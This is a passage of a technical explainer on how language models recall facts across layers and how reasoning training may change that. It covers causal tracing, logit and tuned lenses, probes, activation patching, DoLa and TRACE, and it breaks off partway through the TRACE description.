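# How reasoning training changes factual recall across the layers of a language model

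## How does a language model recall a fact, and what is reasoning training?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training on very large amounts of text stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a model can usually complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without looking anything up. Researchers call these stored facts parametric knowledge, to distinguish them from facts a user supplies in the prompt. Since 2022 they have traced how such a fact gets from the weights to the output, at first in models trained only to predict text. Many newer models have also had reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. How much this training changes the way the network recalls facts is a separate question from how much it improves the answers.

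### From prompt to prediction

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The capital of France is" typically becomes five tokens. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer's depth is its position in the stack. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights.

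Every layer contains two blocks. The attention block lets each position take in information from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector and leave the rest of it in place. For the token at position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

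$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a later layer can strengthen what an earlier one put there, or cancel it.

After the last layer, the output layer scores the vector at the final position against every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2) and turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, the final position is "is", and "Paris" should get the highest probability. Only attention moves information between positions, so at some layer it must carry whatever the network has retrieved about France from the position of "France" to the position of "is". Researchers can apply the output layer after an intermediate layer to see which token scores highest at that point.

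### The classic account of recall

Work on recall usually breaks a fact into a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an attribute (Paris). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal states that carry such a fact in GPT-2 XL. Their method, causal tracing, compares several runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". A clean run gives the right answer, Seattle. A corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. Further runs repeat the corruption but each restore one internal state from the clean run. If the probability recovers, that state matters to the prediction. Copying a state from one run into another is called activation patching.

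Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the MLP blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points and the attention blocks for 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs store facts as a kind of lookup table that takes in a vector identifying the subject and outputs stored properties, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt. They supported this by rewriting the weights of one MLP block so that the model gave a new, false attribute for a subject. But Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing layers other than the ones tracing identifies can also change a fact, so a successful edit is weaker evidence of where the fact is stored than it seems.

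In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves through a model as well as where it is located. They studied GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they took about 1,200 queries that it answered correctly and switched off parts of the computation to see how its answers changed. They describe recall as a process with three steps.

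- **Enriching the subject.** Early MLP blocks add associated information to the vector at the subject's last token. When the researchers projected GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" onto the vocabulary, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top tokens for a typical subject were words from Wikipedia passages about it. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP blocks cut that share by about 88%, against less than 30% for attention blocks.
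- **Passing on the relation.** Information from the other words, here "capital of", reaches the final position. Blocking that path lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers lay below those at which the subject's information arrives.
- **Extracting the attribute.** In the middle and upper layers, attention at the final position draws the fitting attribute out of the enriched subject vector. Blocking attention to the subject there lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%.

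The extraction step is selective. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, yet in 68.2% of GPT-2's queries at least one attention block added to the final position an update whose top token was the answer. MLP blocks did so in 31.3% of queries. Geva and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, hold subject-attribute pairs in their own weights, so facts are less confined to MLPs than the 2022 work suggested.

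About a third of the queries showed no extraction by attention under this measure, and reading a vector through the vocabulary is only an approximation, especially in early layers. More importantly, both studies used facts that the model got right, so their account doesn't cover cases in which a correct answer forms but the model then outputs a different one.

### Differences between model families

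GPT-2 and GPT-J are old models, and the account does not carry over unchanged to newer ones. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kinds of intervention to 17 models: five from the GPT family, three of Meta's LLaMA models, five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and four that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The study used 100 factual sentences that each model completed correctly and focused on the last token of the subject.

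The GPT models and most of the LLaMA models fitted the classic picture, in which early MLP blocks contribute most to factual recall. The Qwen models did not fit this picture. Restoring their early attention blocks recovered much of the lost probability, and removing the output of those blocks sharply reduced the number of subject-related words among the model's top 50 tokens. In the other families, LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the removal test, and GPT-2 Large showed a clear attention effect in the restoration test. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these alone explained the pattern.

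The Qwen result can be interpreted in more than one way. In another test, the researchers restored a clean state but kept one block corrupted. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reduced the effect by only 8% when the block was the most influential attention layer, but by 84% when it was the most influential MLP layer. Choe and colleagues attribute the gap to the method, since information can bypass a blocked attention layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reported a similar early attention effect in GPT-J, but found that holding attention fixed left the results unchanged. It suggested that these attention blocks were piecing together names that span several tokens. However, the Qwen pattern persisted when Choe's team repeated the restoration test with one-token subjects, which need no piecing together. Early attention clearly contributes something in Qwen, but that doesn't show that it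 stores the facts, and the early MLP blocks remain important in every family.

The four DeepSeek checkpoints are reasoning-distilled models, so this study is direct but coarse evidence on reasoning training and factual recall. Their value as evidence depends on which models they were trained from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) names those starting models, and the table lists them with the results of the removal test.

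| Distilled checkpoint | Starting model | Early blocks whose removal reduced subject-related words |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Attention |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Inconsistent result |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Attention and MLP |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | MLP |

Choe and colleagues found that the distilled models mostly resembled the model families they came from. The study includes the starting models for the 14B and Llama checkpoints. The two smaller Qwen checkpoints started from mathematics models that the study did not test, so comparing them with ordinary Qwen2.5 mixes the effects of two changes in training. None of the 17 models had itself been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The tests compare blocks at the subject's position, so they do not show at what depth the correct answer becomes the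 top prediction at the end of the prompt.

One study offers weak evidence that recall and reasoning occupy different layers, which would be a reason to expect reasoning training to change recall little. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) argued that recall occurs in early and middle layers and reasoning in deeper ones. Disabling the parts they linked to recall lowered factual accuracy by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling the parts they linked to reasoning lowered them by 3% and 14%. The abstract names three model families, but the experiments used one chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 60 prompts. The results for individual layers also fit poorly with the claim about depth, because the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while layers 19 and 25, near the top of the 28-layer model, favoured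 recall.

### The stages of training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on prompts paired with desired responses, raising the probability of each token in those responses. Preference training then makes the model more likely to produce responses that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate more highly. The result is a chat model, also called an instruct model.

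Reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a model by checking the outcome of its attempts instead of giving it example responses to imitate. The model writes an attempt, a program compares the final answer with a reference or runs the code against tests, and the result becomes the reward. The purest published example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and that its responses grew much longer. A reasoning model is one that has learned, by this or another method, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand reasoning examples, reinforcement learning, a large second round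 of fine-tuning, and a last round of reinforcement learning that included preference rewards.

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, 16 in the case of R1-Zero. Each answer $i$ receives a score $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers that score above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, their scores are equal, so no answer is favored over another. GRPO keeps training stable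 by limiting the size of each update and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO uses less memory than the older method, PPO, because it doesn't need an additional network to estimate expected reward.

This procedure reinforces the recall of a fact only indirectly, when the fact appears in answers that score higher than the rest of their group. R1's reasoning data consisted of mathematics, code, logic and about 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Factual knowledge would most obviously help with the science questions.

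Distillation here means supervised training of a smaller model on reasoning traces written by a stronger model. The smaller model learns to imitate the traces and receives no reward for its own attempts. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning traces. The rest included writing, translation and factual question answering. A change in how one of these models recalls facts could come from the reasoning traces or from the question-and-answer examples.

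Hybrid models have a thinking mode that the user can switch off. In Alibaba's Qwen3 series, an empty thinking block at the start of the response turns it off. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for the largest models: fine-tuning on long chains of thought, reinforcement learning with GRPO on 3,995 problems, fine-tuning on a mixture of responses with and without thinking, and then a general round of reinforcement learning. The smaller models, from 0.6B to 14B and the 30B-A3B, acquired both modes by distillation, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also notes. Unlike in the R1 recipe, for part of this distillation the small model generates its own responses and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities on them. Some later Qwen3 checkpoints, including Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, have no switch, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning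 LLMs* (2026). *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes another way to build a hybrid, which is to average the weights of an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model before a final round of fine-tuning.

A model runs on the same weights with thinking on or off, and reasoning training has already changed those weights. Comparing the two modes therefore doesn't show what the training changed. That requires matched checkpoints, which are versions of one model that differ only in the training stage under study.

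### Layers and tokens

Within a single token, recall takes place over a fixed number of layers, as in the path from "France" to "Paris" above. Recall can also continue across the tokens the model writes, because the model runs all its layers again after each new token, with that token added to its input. A reasoning model may write "France" and "Paris" early in its chain of thought and give the answer several hundred tokens later. By then attention can copy "Paris" from the written text, much as it would from a user's prompt, and the layers at the answer position need not retrieve anything from the weights. A comparison between a chat model and a reasoning model therefore depends heavily on which token the researcher examines.

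Better factual answers after reasoning training could have several causes. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two of them, a change in the stored knowledge and a change in how the model retrieves it. DeepSeek reported that an intermediate version of R1 scored 17.8% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, after the initial fine-tuning and 28.2% after the reinforcement learning that followed. These scores don't show where in the network the change occurred. The first question is whether reinforcement learning for reasoning, or distillation from a reasoning model, changes the layer at which a correct fact appears and how likely later layers are to displace it, compared with base and chat versions of the same model. The second is whether interpretability tools fitted to one version still work on the next.

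## How can one see a fact appear and disappear across layers?

To find the layer at which a model recalls a fact, researchers have to inspect the computation before it finishes. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and a researcher examines the residual stream vector after layer 20. Different methods can support three different claims about that vector. The first is that "Rome" is decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the vector. The second is that the model's own output layer, applied at that depth, favours "Rome" over the alternatives. The third is that the model uses the information, so altering it would alter the answer.

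An answer that the output layer favours is also decodable, because the output layer is one way to decode it. But an answer can be decodable without the output layer favouring it, and neither property shows that the model uses the answer. "The model has the answer by layer 20" could mean that the answer is decodable by then, that the output layer favours it, or that the model uses it.

### Reading the prediction early

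The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output layer to an intermediate state:

$$p^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(x^{\ell})\big).$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and Norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer. The output matrix $W_U$ has one row per token in the vocabulary, so multiplying by it gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax turns logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$.

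Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the final state equals $x^{\ell}$ plus the updates from all later layers. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the logit lens sets those updates to zero. At the last layer no updates remain, so the reading should match the model's output exactly. At earlier layers the reading is an approximation, and its quality varies by model. It works reasonably well on GPT-2, but in BLOOM and OPT-125M the top token at more than half the layers was often just the input token.

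Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens is systematically biased. They averaged its probabilities for each token over a large body of text and compared them with the averages at the final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and one with 12 billion, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A token can therefore rank first at a middle layer partly because the lens gives it too much probability on every prompt.

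One cause is that a model may represent the same information in different directions at different depths. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

$$q^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_{\ell}x^{\ell} + b_{\ell})\big).$$

The matrix $A_{\ell}$ translates from the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the vector $b_{\ell}$ stands in for what the skipped layers add on average. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only $A_{\ell}$ and $b_{\ell}$, to minimize the average of

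$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^{L}\,\|\,q^{\ell}) = \sum_v p^{L}_v \log\frac{p^{L}_v}{q^{\ell}_v},$$

the KL divergence between the model's final prediction $p^{L}$ and the lens's prediction. In the tests by Belrose and colleagues, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. This keeps the lens from learning facts that the model never expresses, but it can make overwriting harder to study. When the model ends on a wrong answer, the training pulls readings from earlier layers towards that answer, which could hide a right answer in the middle layers. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the learned map may obscure intermediate steps, and cite evidence that the tuned lens skips more of them than the logit lens does.

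A newer method, the Jacobian lens, uses derivatives instead of a fitted correction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) defines a matrix $J_{\ell}$ as the effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final-layer state, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and reads out $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_{\ell}x^{\ell}))$. The average covers the current position and all later ones, so a token ranks high if the state makes it more likely now or later in the text. The lens therefore measures factual recall less precisely than a next-token prediction does. Readings from roughly the first third of the model are noisy, and the basic version covers only single-token words.

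### A right answer that loses its lead

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. For simplicity, treat "Canberra" and "Sydney" as single tokens and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

| | Logit of "Canberra" | Logit of "Sydney" | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 2 | 0 | $e^2/(e^2+e^0) = 0.88$ |
| Last layer | 2 | 3 | $e^2/(e^2+e^3) = 0.27$ |

The later layers raise the score of "Sydney" by 3 and leave the score of "Canberra" unchanged, so the probability of "Canberra", the right answer, falls from 0.88 to 0.27. The right answer is "overwritten" here only in the sense that another answer now scores higher.

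To establish this in a real model, a researcher needs a common zero point for the two layers. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of (2, 3) and (−1, 0) both give "Canberra" a probability of 0.27, even though its logit is 3 lower in the second pair. One way to set a common zero point is to subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary at each layer. The normalization also affects the comparison because it divides by the size of the state. If later layers add large, unrelated components, the score of "Canberra" can shrink even though nothing has removed the information.

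The difference between the two logits, which goes from +2 to −1, does not depend on the baseline. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend the logit difference over probability for this kind of work, noting that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. They also advise checking the individual scores, because the difference doesn't show which of the two answers moved.

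The choice of competing tokens matters just as much. Suppose we add the token "the" to the two cities, with a logit of 6 at both layers. The probability of "Canberra" is then about 0.018 at layer 20 and 0.017 at the last layer, so the collapse almost disappears, and neither city ranks first at either layer. Published studies differ in which tokens they compare. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks only the four options of a multiple-choice question and defines a layer's accuracy as the share of questions on which the correct option ranks first. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, apply the softmax only to the answer letters. A readout of the letters shows when the model selects "B", but the model may have retrieved the fact behind that option some layers earlier.

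Kim and colleagues also measure the layer at which the final answer takes the lead and keeps it. In the example, this is the layer where "Sydney" moves ahead, so the measure does not record the earlier lead of "Canberra". Studying overwriting therefore requires the scores at every layer. It also requires a rule for what counts as a lead, because the right answer can come first at some layer by luck. Five independent random rankings of four options would put the right one first at least once on 76% of questions. The figure is lower for neighbouring layers, which are far from independent, but it is still sensible to require a minimum margin or a lead lasting several layers.

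### How much the choice of lens matters

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, ran both lenses on the same prompts. Billa studied whether the logit lens can predict the layers at which steering works. Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the output towards a chosen answer. The geography set includes prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" (France) and "Japan is located in" (Asia). For each layer, Billa reports the share of prompts on which the correct token ranks first in the entire vocabulary. A value of 0.260 means that the correct token ranked first on 26% of the prompts, not that its probability was 0.26.

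| Model | Layer, counting from 0 | Raw logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 of 25 | 0.260 | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 27 | 0.002 | 0.576 |

In Gemma, the right answer ranks first on about a quarter of the prompts with one lens and on more than two thirds with the other. Recall also peaks at different layers, at layer 25 (0.280) with the raw lens and at layer 22 with the tuned lens. If a researcher used the raw lens on a base model and the tuned lens on its reasoning version, the difference between lenses could be mistaken for an effect of training.

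The Qwen figures need more caution. Layer 27 is the last layer, where the raw lens should reproduce the model's output, so a true value of 0.002 would mean that the model almost never answers correctly. Billa treats the low reading as an artifact of normalization. The software may store the last state already normalized, so that the lens normalizes it again. Gemma has a similar mismatch, with a raw-lens reading of 0.280 at the last layer even though the model answers 60.1% of the geography prompts correctly. Billa suggests that Gemma's final layer has a different structure, since the tuned lens did not remove the drop there, but by the formula the two numbers should still agree. Layer 22 of Gemma is therefore the better illustration. Comparing the last-layer reading with the model's actual output is an easy check for any study of this kind.

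In Billa's tests, the raw lens was generally better for choosing which layer to steer. On four of five tasks, the layer with the highest raw reading was the best or nearly the best one. The tuned lens picked the best layer only for geography, but Billa finds it more useful for showing when information first emerges.

### Decoding with a probe

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on the model's internal states, using labels they supply. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a statement is true, it computes

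$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x^{\ell} + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the direction $w$ and the offset $b$. High accuracy on new examples shows that the property is decodable at that layer. The output matrix plays no part, so a probe can succeed where the logit lens finds nothing.

A probe can also be accurate at a layer without showing that the model uses the information there. Billa trained probes to separate prompts with one particular answer from the rest, and they exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including the first. The model's states have 2,304 dimensions, which gives a probe many ways to separate two groups. Billa then steered the model by adding the difference between the two groups' average states, which had no effect at the early layers. For a task on sequences such as the months of the year, steering at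 the probe's most accurate layer raised the probability of the target answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best. This does not prove that the model ignores the early information, since the added vector may have missed the direction that matters.

Billa also trained a more flexible probe, a small neural network that corrected the states before they reached the output layer. At its best layer, this probe got every geography answer right, while the model itself got 60.1%. But the probe may have learned some answers from its training labels, so some of the facts may have come from the probe rather than the model's states.

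Barez and colleagues recommend checking a probe with a control task. Researchers assign random labels to the same inputs, train an identical probe on them and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. If the real probe scores 95% and the control 90%, most of the real probe's accuracy reflects its capacity to fit arbitrary labels.

To get from decoding to use, researchers can delete what the probe found. They replace the state $x$ with

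$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

which removes the component along the probe's direction, and let the model continue. If its answers get worse, the direction probably mattered. If they stay the same, the model may hold another copy of the information elsewhere.

### Testing what the model uses

Activation patching, the method behind the 2022 work on GPT-2 XL, directly tests whether the model can use information in a hidden state. In *PatchLens* (2026), Lincroft, Chan and colleagues took the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The logit lens ranked "France" first there and "Paris" third. When they copied the state into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so the state carried enough information to produce "Paris" even though the logit lens favoured "France".

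The direction of copying determines what the test can show. Copying a state from a correct run into an incorrect one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, restoring A alone does not restore the answer, but damaging A alone breaks it. If either is enough, restoring A restores the answer, but damaging A has no effect because B still works. Real models contain such backups. In one study they cite, other components compensated for about 70% of the effect of a disabled one, so damaging a single component can greatly understate its importance.

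The same logic gives a direct test of overwriting. If "Canberra" loses the lead in the late layers, a researcher can replace those layers' updates with the ones from a reworded question that the model answers correctly. If "Canberra" then regains the lead, the original updates caused it to lose the lead. A lens alone can show only that the top answer changed at that depth.

Most experiments patch one component at a time, and Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse what this leaves open. Suppose that replacing the output of component B moves a logit difference by 0.5. Single patches generally cannot show whether B would still have that effect after a change in an earlier component, A. Testing this requires four readings of the logit difference $y$:

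$$\big[y(A',B') - y(A',B)\big] - \big[y(A,B') - y(A,B)\big],$$

where a prime marks a replaced output. A result of zero means that B's effect does not depend on A. Kadu and colleagues tried the test on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that picks out the right name to complete a sentence. In the median run, the change in B's effect was only 2.62% of that effect's typical size. They treat the result as exploratory, and it offers no guarantee for factual recall. The issue matters for comparisons between checkpoints because further training alters many components at once, so the effect of a layer in a chat model may not carry over to the reasoning model.

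A cruder intervention is to remove layer $\ell$, so that $x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1}$, and record the change in accuracy. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they scored the models by the likelihood of each option, accuracy fell mainly when they removed the earliest layers. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy. The questions and weights were the same, so a layer's apparent importance depended on the scoring method.

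Removing a layer can lower accuracy even if the layer did not store the fact. The layer might instead prepare the input, select an answer or keep the text coherent. Removing it also gives later layers a state unlike those they received in training, and that mismatch may cause the drop.

Some comparisons of checkpoints do not test for facts at all. They feed the same text to models A and B and compute the cosine similarity of their states at each layer:

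$$\cos(x_A^{\ell}, x_B^{\ell}) = \frac{x_A^{\ell} \cdot x_B^{\ell}}{\|x_A^{\ell}\|\,\|x_B^{\ell}\|}.$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The measure can show which layers training changed most, but it can stay close to 1 even when the top answer changes.

### What a comparison between training stages has to control

Each of these methods describes one model on one set of prompts. Researchers have to rule out several other explanations before they can attribute a difference between two models to reasoning training.

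The checkpoints should be matched, which is difficult. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compare Qwen2.5 chat models with DeepSeek's distilled models of the same size and architecture. They acknowledge that the training differences within each pair combine reinforcement learning, supervised training and distillation. DeepSeek's 7B and 14B models also did not start from the chat models they are compared with. A cleaner comparison would use checkpoints saved before and after each stage of a single training run.

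Both models should also receive the same prompt in the same format. Chat and reasoning models normally take their input in a template, a set of special markers around the user's message, which a base model has usually not learned to follow. The last token before the answer might be "is" in a plain prompt, but a template ends with a marker that opens the model's reply. If "Paris" appears at a late layer after that marker, the cause could be the format instead of the training. Running every checkpoint on the plain prompt, and the post-trained ones on the template too, would separate the two effects.

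When thinking is on, the first token after the prompt begins the chain of thought, so a low score for "Paris" at that point is not evidence of poor recall. Researchers can turn thinking off or start the reply with words such as "The answer is", as long as they treat every checkpoint the same way. If a model has no switch for thinking, they can insert an empty thinking block, though training may not have prepared the model for it. A reading taken after a full chain of thought measures something different, since the model may only be copying the answer from it.

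Comparisons should therefore match token positions by their role in the sentence rather than by their number. The last token of the subject, the last token of the question and the token just before the answer can give very different readings, and adding a template or a chain of thought shifts all three positions.

Answers that span several tokens complicate every readout. In one version of Llama 3.1, "Colosseum" takes four tokens, Lincroft and colleagues note. The model's probability for a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

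$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}).$$

A lens can read each step in turn, but the rest of a name is often easy to predict once its first part is in the text. The first token is therefore usually the best evidence of recall, unless the rival answer starts with the same token, as with "New York" and "New Delhi". Billa proposes reading the first token, averaging over the steps, or adding up the probabilities of all tokens that fit the answer, but has not tested these options systematically. Even a one-digit answer can be split. Mistral's tokenizer separates it into a space marker and the digit, so Billa had to change the code to score the digit.

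Finally, each checkpoint needs its own tuned lens. If a lens fitted to the base model is less accurate on a reasoning model, the right answer will seem to appear later than it does. Kim and colleagues used separate lenses for Llama-3-8B and its chat version. The error from sharing a lens can be small. When Belrose and colleagues applied a lens fitted on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna, a chat model derived from it, the reading worsened by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text. That was in 2023, before the current kind of reasoning training, so researchers should measure the error again for newer models. But separate lenses can hide a change in direction. If training moves a fact's representation to a new direction without changing the layer at which it appears, each lens will learn its own translation and the two readings will be the same. Running the shared lens as well would reveal the change.

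The choice of questions can also determine the result. A comparison of overwriting has to test both checkpoints on the same questions and, unlike the early studies of recall, include questions that one or both checkpoints get wrong.

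## Do later layers really overwrite correct answers?

A model can arrive at a wrong answer in several ways. The right answer may have ranked first at an earlier layer and then lost its lead, which is called overwriting or suppression. Several answers may have competed through most of the layers without any of them gaining a secure lead. Or the right answer may have begun to form only in the last few layers, too weakly to win, or never have formed. Researchers have reported all of these patterns, but with different models, questions and readouts, so their results contradict each other less than they seem to.

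### Contrasting late layers with early ones

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, observed that LLaMA-7B was still changing its predictions of names and dates in its last few layers. They asked the 32-layer model who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and in what year, and compared the prediction at every second layer with the final one. From the middle layers on, the predictions closely matched the final one for function words such as "was" and for words copied from the question, but for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" they still differed strongly near the last layer. They inferred that the late layers were adding factual knowledge.

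Their method, also called DoLa, therefore rewards tokens that gain probability late. At each step it picks the earlier layer $M$ whose prediction differs most from that of the last layer $N$, and scores each token $v$ by

$$\log \frac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)},$$

where $q$ is the probability at that layer. It ignores tokens less than a tenth as probable as the model's top token. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.4 at both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Their scores are 0 and log 3 = 1.10, so DoLa chooses "Olympia", although the model alone would choose "Seattle".

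DoLa assumes that later layers add facts, so it should help where they do and do harm where they displace facts instead. In the earlier example, the probability of "Canberra" falls from 0.88 to 0.27 while that of "Sydney" rises from 0.12 to 0.73. DoLa then scores "Canberra" at −1.19 and "Sydney" at 1.81, which lowers the probability of "Canberra" further, to 0.05.

In practice it often does neither. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. One test was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the true answer scores highest. DoLa raised MC1 from 26% to 32% on LLaMA-7B and from 23% to 26% on Pythia 6.9B. It made no difference on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and it lowered the score on Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. The original evaluation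 had also left out a softmax. Correcting this reduced LLaMA-7B's score on MC2, the share of probability that goes to true answers, from 64% to 52%, still well above the 41% without DoLa.

The same study offers an explanation. The probabilities of the right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers and began to rise at the same layer, so an early layer gives little evidence of which answer is right. Dividing by an early layer's probabilities also doesn't help if they are nearly uniform, because the ranking of the tokens stays the same. *PruneCD* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa often picked the earliest layer available, and the distributions it used had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the model's output. The maximum for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76, so these distributions were almost uniform. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that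 DoLa removed only 8.3% of the confident errors of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Following candidate answers through the layers

Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, argues that no fixed rule about depth can work, because the last layer is more truthful than the middle ones on some questions and less truthful on others. TRACE is an algorithm that decides question by question. It takes a list of possible answers, runs the model on the question followed by each of them, and applies the logit lens at every layer. Candidate $i$, with tokens $v_{i,1},\dots,v_{i,m_i}$, receives the score

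$$s_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i} \log p^{\ell}(v_{i,t})$$

at layer $\ell$. This is the average log-probability of its tokens, each given the text before it. The result is a table with one row per candidate and one column per layer, starting with layer 0, the state before any layer has run.

TRACE then measures how complicated the contest is. It takes the second half of the stack without the last layer, subtracts the average score of the candidates at each layer, and multiplies the resulting matrix by its transpose. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the product it computes an effective dimension,

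$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the layers all express a single pattern of preference and differ only in its strength or direction, only one eigenvalue is nonzero and the dimension is 1. This is always true when there are two candidates. With eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the dimension is 100/82, or 1.22. Which correction to use depends on the dimension and on an index that Ranade computes from the model's weights.

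- When the dimension exceeds 1.0015, TRACE looks for the layer with the clearest favourite, measured by the gap between the top two candidates relative to the entropy. It adopts that layer's answer if the last layer is uncertain and a layer in the second half of the stack had a much larger gap.
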